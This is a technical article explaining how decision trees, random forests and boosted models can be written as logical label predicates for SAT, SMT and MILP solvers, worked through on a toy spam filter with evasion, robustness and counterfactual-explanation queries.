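# Writing Decision Trees, Logistic Regression and Neural Networks as Logical Conditions for a Given Label

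## What it means to write a classifier as a logical condition

A classifier is a program that takes a list of an item's features and outputs one label from a fixed set. Features are measured properties, such as the number of links in a message or the income of an applicant. Spam filters are classifiers, as are the models that banks use to approve loans and the detectors that sort network traffic into benign and malicious. A learning algorithm usually sets the model's internal numbers by fitting them to past examples. It is easy to run the trained model on one input and see the label. It is much harder to know how the model labels inputs that nobody has tried, even after testing a few thousand others.

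A trained classifier is a mathematical function that can be rewritten as a logical formula, a condition on the features that is true exactly when the model outputs a chosen label. General-purpose solvers can then use the formula to search for inputs of interest. Security researchers use these solvers to check whether an attacker can change a label, or to prove that nobody can within stated limits. Others look for the smallest change that would turn a refused loan into an approved one. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, credits Pulina and Tacchella with the first encoding of neural networks as constraints for verification, in 2010, some years before the subject became popular.

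Consider, as an example, a message filter with two features: x1, the number of links in the message, and x2, the age of the sender's account in days. It labels each message ham (deliver it), review (hold it for a person to look at) or spam (block it). A message with four links from a 200-day-old account is the point (4, 200). Some models are easier to write with the age in hundreds of days, b = x2/100, so b = 2 for this message. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take. Here, the number of links is a whole number from 0 to 20, and the account age is a whole number from 0 to 2,000. All combinations of these values make up the feature space, which has 21 × 2,001 = 42,021 points. The classifier is a function f that gives each point exactly one label.

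### Atoms, formulas and solvers

The smallest piece of a formula is an atom, a single true-or-false test such as "x1 ≤ 2.5". Three connectives combine atoms into larger formulas. A conjunction A ∧ B is true when both parts are true, a disjunction A ∨ B when at least one is, and a negation ¬A when A is false. An implication A ⇒ B is shorthand for ¬A ∨ B, so it is false only when A is true and B is false. For example, ¬(x1 ≤ 2.5) ∧ (x2 ≤ 30) is true of a message with four links from a 10-day-old account and false of one with four links from a 200-day-old account.

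A formula is satisfiable if at least one choice of values for its variables makes it true, and valid if every choice does. A formula is therefore valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. For example, (x1 ≤ 2.5) ∨ (x1 > 2) is valid because its negation, (x1 > 2.5) ∧ (x1 ≤ 2), has no solution. A program that searches for solutions can thus also prove that a statement holds for every input, if it is given the statement's negation and establishes that no solution exists.

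Three kinds of program do the hunting:

- A SAT solver decides whether a formula of purely true-or-false variables is satisfiable. According to Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, modern ones routinely handle millions of variables.
- An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, such as x1 + 3·x2 ≤ 10. It returns either "sat", with values that make the formula true, or "unsat".
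- A solver for mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, takes a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and finds the solution that makes a chosen linear quantity as small as possible. It has no built-in "or", so a variable restricted to 0 and 1 stands in for one.

Albarghouthi treats satisfiability in linear arithmetic and MILP as equivalent problems. He prefers SMT for its flexibility, since an SMT solver can combine arithmetic with other kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning about text strings, but he says a MILP solver may sometimes be faster.

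### The label predicate

The label predicate of a classifier f is the formula φ(x, y) that is true if and only if f(x) = y. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020) call it the characteristic formula of the model and define it for classifiers with two outputs, 0 and 1. The same definition works for any number of labels.

A hand-written stand-in for a trained filter is enough to see it at work. Suppose the filter outputs ham for any message with at most two links. For messages with more links it outputs spam if the account is at most 30 days old, and review otherwise. Then:

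φ(x, ham) = (x1 ≤ 2.5)

φ(x, spam) = ¬(x1 ≤ 2.5) ∧ (x2 ≤ 30)

φ(x, review) = ¬(x1 ≤ 2.5) ∧ ¬(x2 ≤ 30)

Substituting (4, 200) makes the ham and spam formulas false and the review formula true, so the label is review. Since f gives every input exactly one label, exactly one of the three formulas is true at every point. This gives a check on encodings of any size. The conjunction of any two different labels' formulas must be unsatisfiable, and the disjunction of all the labels' formulas must be valid on the feature space; otherwise the encoding has a bug.

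Karimi and colleagues generate the formula mechanically from the model, written as a program of assignments, if-then-else branches, loops with a fixed number of rounds and a return statement. They unroll the loops and collect every route an execution could take. Each route becomes a conjunction of its branch conditions and assignments, and the disjunction of all the routes is the label predicate. For a decision tree, a route is a path from the root to a leaf. The formula may contain auxiliary variables for intermediate values, such as the output of a hidden unit in a neural network. The input fixes their values, so they add no freedom. Because the method works on programs, the same definition covers decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks.

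"If and only if" means that the formula must allow everything the model does and nothing else. An encoding that meets both requirements is exact. An encoding that meets only the first is an over-approximation. With an over-approximation, a proof that no bad input exists still holds for the model, but the solver may find a bad input that the real model handles correctly.

### Checking an input is cheap, finding one is not

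If x is given, evaluating φ(x, y) means running the model and comparing its output with y. A spam filter does this for every message, and writing the filter as a logical condition doesn't help with this.

The formula becomes useful when x is unknown, for example when we ask whether a given sender could write any message that the filter labels ham. The solver then has to consider the whole feature space. For the toy filter, it could try all 42,021 points instantly. But fifty yes-or-no features already make about 10^15 points, and a 28-by-28-pixel image with 256 shades of grey per pixel has roughly 10^1888 possible versions, so trying them one by one is impractical. Solvers instead reason about whole regions. Once a solver has x1 ≥ 3, for example, it can rule out every solution that needs x1 ≤ 2.5 without checking individual messages.

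The "classifier decision problem", as Marques-Silva calls it, is to decide whether any input receives label c. He notes that it is NP-complete for random forests (collections of trees that vote) and for neural networks. This means that a proposed answer can be checked quickly, here by running the model on it, but no known method finds answers quickly in every case. The problem is easy for a single decision tree. He also thinks people give such hardness results too much weight, since solvers often handle very large instances of problems that are hard in theory. Karimi and colleagues had mixed results, with queries taking seconds for logistic regression but some taking hours for a network with twenty hidden units.

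### Questions to put to the predicate

Let v be a given input and c the label the model gives it. For the filter, v = (4, 200) and c = review. Let P(x) be a formula for the permitted changes, meaning the inputs that somebody could turn v into.

**Evasion.** An attacker wants a permitted input with some other label, which is a solution of

P(x) ∧ ¬φ(x, c).

If the new label must be a particular label t, φ(x, t) replaces ¬φ(x, c). Suppose the sender can add or remove one link and wait up to 30 days, so that P(x) is (3 ≤ x1 ≤ 5) ∧ (200 ≤ x2 ≤ 230). The formula is then unsatisfiable, because ham requires x1 ≤ 2.5, which contradicts 3 ≤ x1, and spam requires x2 ≤ 30, which contradicts 200 ≤ x2. If the sender can change two links instead of one, (2, 200) satisfies the formula and the message goes straight to the inbox.

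**Robustness.** The defender wants the opposite, that every permitted input keeps its label:

for all x, P(x) ⇒ φ(x, c).

This holds exactly when the evasion formula is unsatisfiable, so both parties can use the same solver call. The solver returns either "sat" with a working attack or "unsat", which proves that no attack exists within P. Albarghouthi presents this as a general template in which the encoded model and a precondition on the input must together imply a postcondition on the output. In his example, P contains every image in which each pixel is within 0.1 of the corresponding pixel in a picture of a cat, and the postcondition is that the network still scores "cat" above "dog".

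Other requirements fit the same template. Engineers use tree ensembles to predict lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake, and *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) states physical requirements on such models as formulas about all inputs, negates each one and gives it to the SMT solver Z3. Some requirements need two copies of the predicate. That adding links should never turn spam into ham, for instance, means that

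φ(x, spam) ∧ φ(x′, ham) ∧ (x1′ ≥ x1) ∧ (x2′ = x2)

has no solution, and for the stand-in filter it has none. Somebody still has to think of the requirement. Albarghouthi is among those who argue that this is harder than the verification itself.

**The nearest input with another label.** A person whom a model has turned down wants to know the least that would have to change. Karimi and colleagues put this to a solver by adding a distance formula, true when x lies within δ of v. They divide the change in each numerical feature by that feature's range, which puts links and days on a common scale and lets the total distance run from 0 to 1. The combined formula for a target label t is

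φ(x, t) ∧ (distance from x to v is at most δ).

Solving one such formula shows only whether a suitable input exists within δ, so a binary search over δ calls the solver repeatedly. The search starts with bounds of 0 and 1 and tests the midpoint. If the solver finds an input, the midpoint becomes the new upper bound; if it proves that none exists, the midpoint becomes the new lower bound.

To find the nearest ham message to (4, 200), we can repeatedly ask a solver for one within a distance δ, where distance is the larger of the two scaled changes. The solver finds one at δ = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, none at 0.0625 or 0.09375, and one at 0.109375. After these six calls, the smallest distance must lie between 0.09375 and 0.109375. The true value is 0.1, which is a change of two links out of a range of twenty. Each call halves the gap, so the number of calls needed for a tolerance of ε grows only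 with log(1/ε). A tolerance of 0.001 takes ten calls, and 0.00001 takes seventeen. The final lower bound also certifies that no input with the wanted label exists at that distance or nearer, which a method that only finds good candidates cannot do.

On income, credit and bail data, Karimi and colleagues found inputs that were on average 70.2%, 75.4% and 21.1% nearer than those found by competing methods. The improvement depends partly on the data. One competing method searches the dataset for the closest person with the other label. On the bail data, it came within a few percent of the optimum for every type of model, probably because the five mostly categorical features allow few distinct combinations of values.

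**Which feature values guarantee the label.** An abductive explanation is a set S of features that is enough to force the label when they keep their values from v, whatever the other features do:

for all x, (xi = vi for every i in S) ⇒ φ(x, c).

The set must also be minimal, so that dropping any member breaks the guarantee. The stand-in filter labels a message with one link from a 200-day-old account as ham, and {links} explains this because the account's age makes no difference. For (4, 200), neither feature is enough alone, since a younger account with four links gives spam and fewer links at age 200 give ham. The explanation is therefore {links, account age}.

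*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) describes a method for finding such a set that starts with all the features fixed and tries releasing them one at a time. At each step, the solver receives the remaining fixed values, the domains, the encoded classifier and the negated prediction. If it returns "unsat", the feature is unnecessary and stays released; otherwise, the feature is fixed again. One pass is enough because adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes the set insufficient, so the method needs at most one solver call per feature. The result is minimal, but releasing the features in a different order might have produced a shorter explanation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that finding the shortest explanation requires a more computationally demanding optimisation.

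A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values somebody could change, leaving the rest alone, to get a different label. The evasion formula tests whether a set allows such a change when P(x) fixes every feature outside it. For (4, 200), both {links} and {account age} qualify. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) points out that a contrastive explanation guarantees only that some new value works, and that the solver's example is a single point. The paper proposes explanations that guarantee the new label over a whole region by stating which features change, which must stay as they are, and which are free to vary. For the stand-in filter, cutting the links to two guarantees ham at any account age, but making the account 30 days old guarantees spam only if the links stay at four.

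### Adding limits on realistic inputs

A solver makes use of any freedom that the formula leaves it. In the nearest-ham search it would have answered 2.5 links, at a distance of 0.075, had the formula not required whole numbers. If any label other than review had been acceptable, the nearest input would have been (4, 30), at 0.085, which asks for an account to become 170 days younger. The cure is to write down what is realistic as one more formula, T(x), and conjoin it:

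P(x) ∧ T(x) ∧ ¬φ(x, c).

For the filter, T(x) could require that both features are whole numbers and that x2 ≥ 200, because accounts only get older. The smallest change that flips the label is then removing two links.

Karimi and colleagues found the same problem with data about people. They trained a random forest on census data to predict income and searched for the nearest input with the favourable label. When they measured distance by the largest single change, as in the filter example, 84.4% of the answers required the person's age to change, and 34.2% required the person to get younger. Adding the conjunct age = current age removed the problem, but the nearest acceptable input was then 32.8% farther away on average. This increase in distance also showed how heavily the forest relied on age, a feature that the law often protects.

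Network traffic has much stricter rules than census data. Most of it travels under one of two protocols, TCP or UDP, and TCP packets carry flags that mark events such as the opening of a connection. UDP has no such flags. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, use this as their standard case of a domain constraint, a rule about which combinations of features can occur at all. As a formula it is short:

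(a TCP flag is set) ⇒ (protocol = TCP).

An attack that sets a TCP flag on a UDP flow may fool the classifier, but no such traffic exists, and any system that checks for it could reject it immediately. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) makes the same point with negative port numbers. Similar rules limit which services can appear with each protocol. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) writes these rules as implications, where TCP implies a service from a list that includes SSH and SMTP, and UDP implies one from a list that includes NTP and TFTP.

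Leaving the rules out can make a model look much less robust than it is. Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the adversarial examples from leading attack algorithms broke the constraints of their domain. When they made the attacks comply, the attacked model's accuracy rose by up to 34%. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, because they count an example as correctly classified whenever their repair procedure fails to make it comply, though a more persistent attacker might have succeeded. A solver call with T(x) in the formula would remove this doubt, at least for a model small enough to solve.

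It would still depend on T(x) being right. Sheatsley and colleagues learn their constraints from data by starting with a large set of candidate rules and deleting every rule that an observed example breaks. A false rule can survive because the data contained no exception to it. If T(x) is too strict as a result, it excludes inputs that an attacker could send, and "unsat" does not rule out attacks that use those inputs. To reduce this risk, they use the most permissive set of rules their method can learn. Rules that are too loose do less harm. The solver returns an input that could never occur, a domain expert spots the problem, and the next call includes a conjunct that forbids it.

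## Decision trees: each path a conjunction of threshold tests

A decision tree classifies an item by putting it through a series of true-or-false tests. Each internal node holds one test, usually a comparison between a single feature and a threshold. An input starts at the top node (the root), goes left whenever a test is true and right whenever it is false, and stops at a leaf, which holds a label. A trained version of the message filter might look like this:

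```
links ≤ 2.5?
    yes: account age ≤ 30.5?
             yes: review
             no:  ham
    no:  account age ≤ 365.5?
             yes: spam
             no:  review
```

Learning algorithms often place a threshold halfway between two values in the training data, which is why the example uses 2.5 links. No message has exactly 2.5 links, so the example does not need to address how deployed software rounds its thresholds.

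### From leaves to label predicates

The path condition of a leaf is the conjunction of all the tests on the way to it, with a test negated wherever the route goes right. The filter has four leaves and therefore four path conditions:

p1 = (x1 ≤ 2.5) ∧ (x2 ≤ 30.5), label review

p2 = (x1 ≤ 2.5) ∧ (x2 > 30.5), label ham

p3 = (x1 > 2.5) ∧ (x2 ≤ 365.5), label spam

p4 = (x1 > 2.5) ∧ (x2 > 365.5), label review

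An input reaches a leaf exactly when it satisfies that leaf's path condition. The tree therefore outputs a label exactly when the input satisfies the path condition of at least one leaf with that label, and the label predicate is the disjunction of those conditions:

φ(x, ham) = p2

φ(x, spam) = p3

φ(x, review) = p1 ∨ p4

For the message (4, 200), the test x1 ≤ 2.5 is false, so p1 and p2 are false. The age of 200 days is below 365.5, so p3 is true and p4 is false. The spam predicate is therefore true and the other two are false, so the filter blocks the message.

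### Why the paths need "or" between them

Treating the label as a variable y lets one formula cover every label. Each leaf's formula is the conjunction of its path condition and its label, for example p2 ∧ (y = ham). The disjunction of the four leaf formulas is true exactly when the tree gives x the label y.

It is easy to write "and" here by mistake. Karimi and colleagues build the same leaf formulas, each of which fixes y, but the main text of their paper then joins them by conjunction. For the filter this would give

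p1 ∧ (y = review) ∧ p2 ∧ (y = ham) ∧ p3 ∧ (y = spam) ∧ p4 ∧ (y = review),

which requires x1 to be both at most 2.5 and above 2.5, and y to have three values at once. No input satisfies it. The same goes for any tree with at least two leaves, because the routes to two leaves part at some node, where one path condition contains a test and the other contains its negation. The appendix of the paper gives the correct formula, a disjunction over all paths. The software must have used that version too, since it found an input with the other label for every person in the experiments.

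In a security check, this mistake would make every tree appear immune to attack, because the solver would return "unsat" every time it searched for an input with a target label t.

"And" is correct if each leaf is written as an implication:

(p1 ⇒ y = review) ∧ (p2 ⇒ y = ham) ∧ (p3 ⇒ y = spam) ∧ (p4 ⇒ y = review).

For (4, 200), the implications for p1, p2 and p4 are true because their left-hand sides are false, and the one for p3 requires y = spam. This form is equivalent to the disjunction of leaf formulas because every input satisfies exactly one path condition.

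*Silas* (Bride, Hóu and colleagues, 2019), which describes a tool for training and verifying tree-based models, makes the opposite mistake. It writes each branch as an implication but joins the branches with "or". Any input misses at least one leaf, which makes that leaf's implication true whatever y is, so the whole formula is always true and doesn't restrict the label. A verifier using this formula would never give a false proof, but it would reject every requirement that some pair of input and label could break, even when the tree satisfies it. Some of the paper's models did pass verification, so the code probably differs from the printed definition. A short companion paper, Bride, Dong and colleagues' *Towards Dependable and Explainable Machine Learning Using Automated Reasoning*, correctly uses a conjunction along each branch and a disjunction over the branches for a class.

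### Nested conditions and node variables

The tree can also go into a solver in its original shape, as nested if-then-else conditions. Writing ite(c, A, B) for "if c then A, else B", the filter is

ite(x1 ≤ 2.5, ite(x2 ≤ 30.5, y = review, y = ham), ite(x2 ≤ 365.5, y = spam, y = review)).

SMT solvers generally accept this operator directly. It is shorthand for (c ∧ A) ∨ (¬c ∧ B), or equivalently (c ⇒ A) ∧ (¬c ⇒ B). Expanding it at every node with the first form and distributing ∧ over ∨ gives the disjunction of paths, while expanding it with the second form gives the implications.

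A further option is to give every node a Boolean auxiliary variable that is true when the input reaches the node. The root's variable is always true. Every other variable is true exactly when the parent's variable is true and the input passes the test on the connecting edge. With ⇔ for "has the same truth value as", the route to the spam leaf becomes

r ⇔ (x1 > 2.5)

s ⇔ r ∧ (x2 ≤ 365.5)

s ⇒ (y = spam)

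where r stands for the root's right child and s for the leaf. The other leaves get the same treatment.

*MLCHECK* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) uses node variables in a testing tool. The tool trains a decision tree to imitate a model whose internals are unavailable, uses Z3 to look for inputs where the tree breaks a requirement, and tries those inputs on the real model. If the real model handles an input correctly, the tool adds the model's output to the training data and eventually retrains the tree.

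The paper's printed constraint for a leaf is y = c, without the guard "if the input reaches this leaf". The constraints for two leaves with different labels would then contradict each other, and the solver could never return a counterexample. But for a decision tree trained on census data, the tool found an average of 214 counterexamples, each a pair of people who differed only in gender and received different predictions. The tool therefore probably includes the guard, and only the printed constraint omits it.

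### Repeated tests become an interval

A deep tree often tests the same feature several times on one path. Suppose a path contains x2 ≤ 365.5, then x2 > 30.5, then x2 ≤ 90.5. The last test makes the first redundant, so the three together mean 30.5 < x2 ≤ 90.5. In general, the lower bound is the largest threshold that the feature must exceed, and the upper bound is the smallest threshold that it must not exceed.

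*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes these intervals while walking down the tree. The root starts with (−∞, ∞) for every feature. A test xi ≤ t changes only the interval of feature i. If that interval is (l, r], the left child gets (l, min(r, t)] and the right child gets (max(l, t), r]. At a leaf, the intervals form a box that contains exactly the inputs reaching that leaf.

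An interval can be empty. If a node in the left branch of x1 ≤ 2.5 tests x1 ≤ 4.5, its right branch requires x1 to be above 4.5 and at most 2.5. No input can reach the leaves under that branch, so the encoder can delete them. If a feature takes only whole numbers, the encoder can also delete leaves whose interval contains no whole number, such as (2.5, 2.9].

The collapse limits a path condition to two atoms per feature, however often the path tests that feature. A path of depth 10 over two features has a condition of at most four atoms.

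### Categories and one-hot features

Some features have no natural order, such as the protocol of a network flow. Bride and colleagues let a node in a *Silas* tree test whether such a feature belongs to a set, for example protocol ∈ {TCP, UDP}. The condition at a leaf then has a set of allowed values for that feature instead of an interval. Taking the left branch intersects this set with the set in the test, and taking the right branch removes the tested values from it.

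Many training libraries accept only numbers, so developers often replace a categorical feature with several 0-or-1 features, one per category. This is one-hot encoding, and exactly one of the new features is 1 for any real item. A tree trained on such data contains tests like tcp ≤ 0.5, meaning "the protocol isn't TCP". Nothing in the tree's own formula prevents a solver from setting both tcp and udp to 1, or all of them to 0. The encoding therefore has to include the rule itself:

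tcp + udp + icmp = 1, with each variable equal to 0 or 1.

Karimi and colleagues add this condition for every categorical feature. One-hot encoding turned the 12 features in their census data into 51, which created many impossible combinations to exclude. They add a similar rule for ordered categories such as education level, where a person who has reached one level must also count as having reached all lower ones.

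Purely Boolean encodings have the same problem with ordinary numbers. If a SAT solver gets variable A for the age test x2 ≤ 30.5 and variable B for x2 ≤ 365.5, it may make A true and B false, which is impossible for any age. The clause A ⇒ B rules this out. PyXAI's *Theories*, part of the documentation of a library for explaining tree-based models, describes such additions as domain theories, which prevent impossible explanations. An SMT solver derives these relations from the arithmetic, but it still needs the one-hot rule.

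### How long the formula gets

A tree with L leaves and depth D has L path conditions with at most D atoms each, so its label predicates together contain at most L × D atoms. A complete tree of depth 10 has 2^10 = 1,024 leaves and reaches this maximum, with 10,240 atoms. This is small for solvers that handle millions of variables. The nested if-then-else form is shorter because each of the 1,023 tests appears once instead of once for every leaf below it. If each node is given its own variable, the formula's length also grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

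The negation of a label predicate has the same form and the same bound. If an input doesn't reach a spam leaf, it must reach one of the others, so

¬φ(x, spam) = p1 ∨ p2 ∨ p4.

Disjunctions of conjunctions do not always have this property. For example, (a1 ∧ b1) ∨ … ∨ (a20 ∧ b20) has 40 atoms, but writing its negation in the same form takes 2^20, or about a million, conjunctions. Trees avoid this growth because every input reaches exactly one leaf.

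This is also useful for SAT solvers, whose standard input is a conjunction of clauses, where a clause is a disjunction of atoms and negated atoms. Multiplying out a disjunction of paths to get clauses can make the formula much longer. Usman, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties*, instead take the leaves with the *other* labels and negate each path condition. For spam, this gives

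(x1 > 2.5 ∨ x2 > 30.5) ∧ (x1 > 2.5 ∨ x2 ≤ 30.5) ∧ (x1 ≤ 2.5 ∨ x2 ≤ 365.5).

The first two clauses together force x1 > 2.5, and the third then forces x2 ≤ 365.5, which gives p3 again. For n leaves and k yes-or-no features, the result has at most n × k literals and needs no auxiliary variables. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) likewise gives a linear-time conversion of a tree into either form, and proves that random forests have no comparably compact form.

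Usman and colleagues wanted trees as clauses so that they could count solutions. They trained trees to recognise mathematical properties of small relations, such as being a partial order, and joined each tree's predicate to the exact definition of the property. Counting the solutions gave the number of inputs in the whole feature space that the tree got wrong. On a test set, 99.4% of the inputs that one tree labelled as partial orders were partial orders. Over all inputs on six elements, only 0.6% were, a result that an approximate solution counter produced in 2.3 seconds. The test set contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but partial orders are very rare among all possible relations, so even a small error rate on the negatives produced far more false positives than true positives.

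### Different trees with the same predicate

A tree applies its tests in a fixed order, which the label predicate doesn't require. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two trees that both compute x1 ∧ x2, one testing x1 first and the other x2. If x1 is missing and x2 is false, the tree that starts with x1 can't get past its first test, even though x2 already makes the conjunction false.

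They write the positive leaves and the negative leaves as two separate disjunctions, then shorten each with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which finds the shortest equivalent disjunction. This also lets them recognise trees that make identical predictions. For a dataset on reoffending, an average of 12,785 near-optimal trees represented only 2,135 different classifiers.

Finding the shortest formula can be slow, however. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) shows that some trees trigger the algorithm's exponential worst case, and proposes faster ways to test equivalence. Two trees disagree somewhere exactly when a leaf of one overlaps a differently labelled leaf of the other, so we can test equivalence by comparing the leaves' boxes in pairs, without finding a shortest formula. For two trees with 1,024 leaves each, that is about a million quick comparisons.

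### Solving by one pass over the leaves

A single tree can output a label exactly when at least one leaf with that label has a non-empty box. If an attacker's permitted changes also form a box, we only need to check whether it overlaps the box of a leaf with another label. In the earlier example, the sender at (4, 200) stays inside the spam leaf if they can change one link and wait up to 30 days. If they can change two links in the same period, they can reach the ham leaf.

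Finding the nearest input with a different label takes little more work. Within a box, we can treat each feature separately. A value already inside its interval stays where it is, and any other value moves to the nearest end. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, prove that this gives the best point in the box whenever the total change is measured as a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, that grow as the feature moves away from its current value. The same point also minimizes the largest scaled change. We find this point for every leaf with the wanted label and choose the one that requires the smallest change.

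For the filter, with links from 0 to 20 and ages from 0 to 2,000 days, the boxes and their nearest points to (4, 200) are:

| Leaf | Label | Links | Age in days | Inputs in the box | Nearest point | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| p1 | review | 0–2 | 0–30 | 93 | (2, 30) | 0.100 |
| p2 | ham | 0–2 | 31–2,000 | 5,910 | (2, 200) | 0.100 |
| p3 | spam | 3–20 | 0–365 | 6,588 | (4, 200) | 0 |
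| p4 | review | 3–20 | 366–2,000 | 29,430 | (4, 366) | 0.083 |

Each of the 42,021 inputs falls in exactly one of the four boxes. Distance is again the larger of the two scaled changes. The smallest change that gets the message out of spam is to wait 166 days, a distance of 166/2,000 = 0.083, and the message is then held for review. A sender who wants it delivered straight away has to remove two links, a distance of 2/20 = 0.1.

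This answer depends on the whole-number rule, since 2.5 links would otherwise be nearer. It also depends on the scaling. If the number of links ranged up to 30, removing two would be a scaled change of only 0.067, which is smaller than the change from waiting.

When features are real numbers, a strict test such as x2 > 365.5 has no smallest solution. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) handles this by adding a small ε to the boundary. If x2 counts whole days, the smallest solution is 366.

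With n nodes and d features, computing all the boxes and distances takes time proportional to n × d. When distance means the largest change to any one feature, Chen and colleagues reduce this to n by updating the distance during the walk through the tree. Calzavara and colleagues give the n × d bound for other common distances, including the sum of the changes and the straight-line distance. Marques-Silva notes that one minimal set of features that guarantees a label can be found in polynomial time. Releasing the features one at a time, as described above, takes one pass over the leaves per feature.

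A general-purpose solver can be much slower than necessary. At a tolerance of 0.00001, Karimi and colleagues needed an average of 9 to 35 seconds per person to find the nearest input for a single tree, depending on the dataset and the distance. Their binary search makes about seventeen solver calls, and each call recomputes facts that are directly available from a pass over the leaves. The solver's advantage is that the same code also handles other models and extra constraints.

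### When constraints link features

A limit on one feature, such as x2 ≥ 200, only shrinks the boxes. If a constraint involves two features, they can no longer be moved separately. Suppose the mail service allows one link per message for every 50 days of account age, so that x1 ≤ x2/50. The original message is allowed, since 200/50 = 4. The nearest point in the box of p1 was (2, 30), but a 30-day-old account can't send any links under this rule, so the nearest permitted point in that box is (0, 30) and the distance rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The nearest points in p2 and p4 satisfy the rule, so the overall answer is still to wait 166 days.

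Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada handle linear constraints of this kind by solving a small optimisation problem inside each leaf and keeping the best result. If the features are real-valued, each problem is a linear program when the cost is linear and a convex quadratic program when the cost is squared distance. Standard solvers are fast at both. The same method covers oblique trees, whose nodes test weighted sums such as 3·x1 − 0.1·x2 ≤ 5, so their leaves are regions with slanted sides instead of boxes. If some features must be whole numbers, each leaf may need a MILP solver, which can take much longer.

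Rules that contain an "or" can split a leaf's box. For example, the rule that only TCP traffic has TCP flags divides a leaf into a part where the protocol is TCP and a part where no flag is set. Each part is still a box, so one such rule at most doubles the work, but m rules can split a leaf into as many as 2^m boxes. One-hot rules are an exception, because the encoder can treat each group of 0-or-1 features as a single feature with a set of allowed categories.

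The constraints alone can make deciding whether any realistic input receives a given label as hard as the general SAT problem. Suppose a tree has a single leaf, so every input gets the same label, and the constraint T(x) that defines realistic inputs is an arbitrary formula over yes-or-no features. Then a realistic input with that label exists exactly when T(x) is satisfiable.

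## Random forests and boosted trees: paths joined by votes and sums

A single decision tree is easy to analyse, but many trees together usually predict better. One common way to combine them is a random forest, which trains each tree on a different random sample of the data and has the trees vote on the label. Another is boosting, which trains the trees one after another, each to correct errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the numbers stored at the leaves the input reaches. In both cases each tree keeps its own path conditions, but the label depends on the paths the input takes through all the trees.

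### Counting votes

Suppose a forest for the message filter has three trees with two leaves each:

```
tree 1:  links ≤ 2.5?          yes: ham       no: spam
tree 2:  account age ≤ 30.5?   yes: spam      no: ham
tree 3:  links ≤ 6.5?          yes: review    no: spam
```

Let N(c) be the number of trees that vote for label c. Then:

N(ham) = ite(x1 ≤ 2.5, 1, 0) + ite(x2 > 30.5, 1, 0)

N(review) = ite(x1 ≤ 6.5, 1, 0)

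N(spam) = ite(x1 > 2.5, 1, 0) + ite(x2 ≤ 30.5, 1, 0) + ite(x1 > 6.5, 1, 0)

For the message (4, 200), each label gets one vote, so the forest needs a tie rule. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, put the labels in a fixed order and let the earliest of the tied labels win. With the order ham, review, spam, the label predicates are

φ(x, ham) = (N(ham) ≥ N(review)) ∧ (N(ham) ≥ N(spam))

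φ(x, review) = (N(review) > N(ham)) ∧ (N(review) ≥ N(spam))

φ(x, spam) = (N(spam) > N(ham)) ∧ (N(spam) > N(review)).

To win, a label must have more votes than every label before it in the order and at least as many as every label after it. The vote on (4, 200) is tied, so the forest delivers the message, but it would block it if spam came first. Ties decide 7,973 of the 42,021 possible inputs, or 19%. Larger forests may have far fewer ties, but a solver looking for a change of label can find them even if they are rare.

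No input satisfies the predicate for review. Review can have more votes than ham only if ham has none. That requires more than two links and a new account, in which case spam has at least two votes. In a forest, unlike in a single tree, a label can appear on a reachable leaf and never win the vote.

Forests in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, average probabilities instead of counting votes. Each leaf holds a probability for every label. If two trees give spam a probability of 0.6 and a third gives it 0.1, spam wins the vote by two to one but loses on the average, 0.43 to 0.57. Izza and colleagues had to modify the library to train forests that use majority votes. A formula that counts votes would be wrong for the library's standard forests, which need the sums described next.

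### Adding leaf values

In a boosted model, each leaf holds a number. With two labels, one sum is enough, for example with spam if the sum is positive and ham otherwise. Suppose the three trees keep their tests but now have these values:

- Tree 1 adds −0.6 for at most two links and 0.5 for more.
- Tree 2 adds 0.4 for an account at most 30 days old and −0.3 for an older one.
- Tree 3 adds −0.1 for at most six links and 0.7 for more.

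The table compares the boosted model with the forest.

| Links | Age in days | Votes of trees 1, 2, 3 | Forest's label | Sum of leaf values | Boosted model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| 0–2 | 0–30 | ham, spam, review | ham (tie) | −0.3 | ham |
| 0–2 | 31–2,000 | ham, ham, review | ham | −1.0 | ham |
| 3–6 | 0–30 | spam, spam, review | spam | 0.8 | spam |
| 3–6 | 31–2,000 | spam, ham, review | ham (tie) | 0.1 | spam |
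| 7–20 | 0–30 | spam, spam, spam | spam | 1.6 | spam |
| 7–20 | 31–2,000 | spam, ham, spam | spam | 0.9 | spam |

With more than two labels, a boosted model has a separate group of trees for each label. The score W(c) is the sum of the values from label c's trees, and the label predicates are the forest's predicates with N replaced by W.

Izza and colleagues give a small example with three species of iris and two trees per species. One flower scores 0.723 for setosa, −0.404 for versicolor and −0.416 for virginica, so its label is setosa. Its petal length of 1.4 cm is enough to guarantee that label, because it fixes the setosa and virginica scores and limits the versicolor score to at most 0.641, whatever the other measurements are.

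They also show that votes are a special case of sums. Each tree gets one copy per label. In the copy for label c, a leaf has value 1 if the original leaf votes for c and 0 otherwise, so each label's score is its number of votes.

### Why one long disjunction fails

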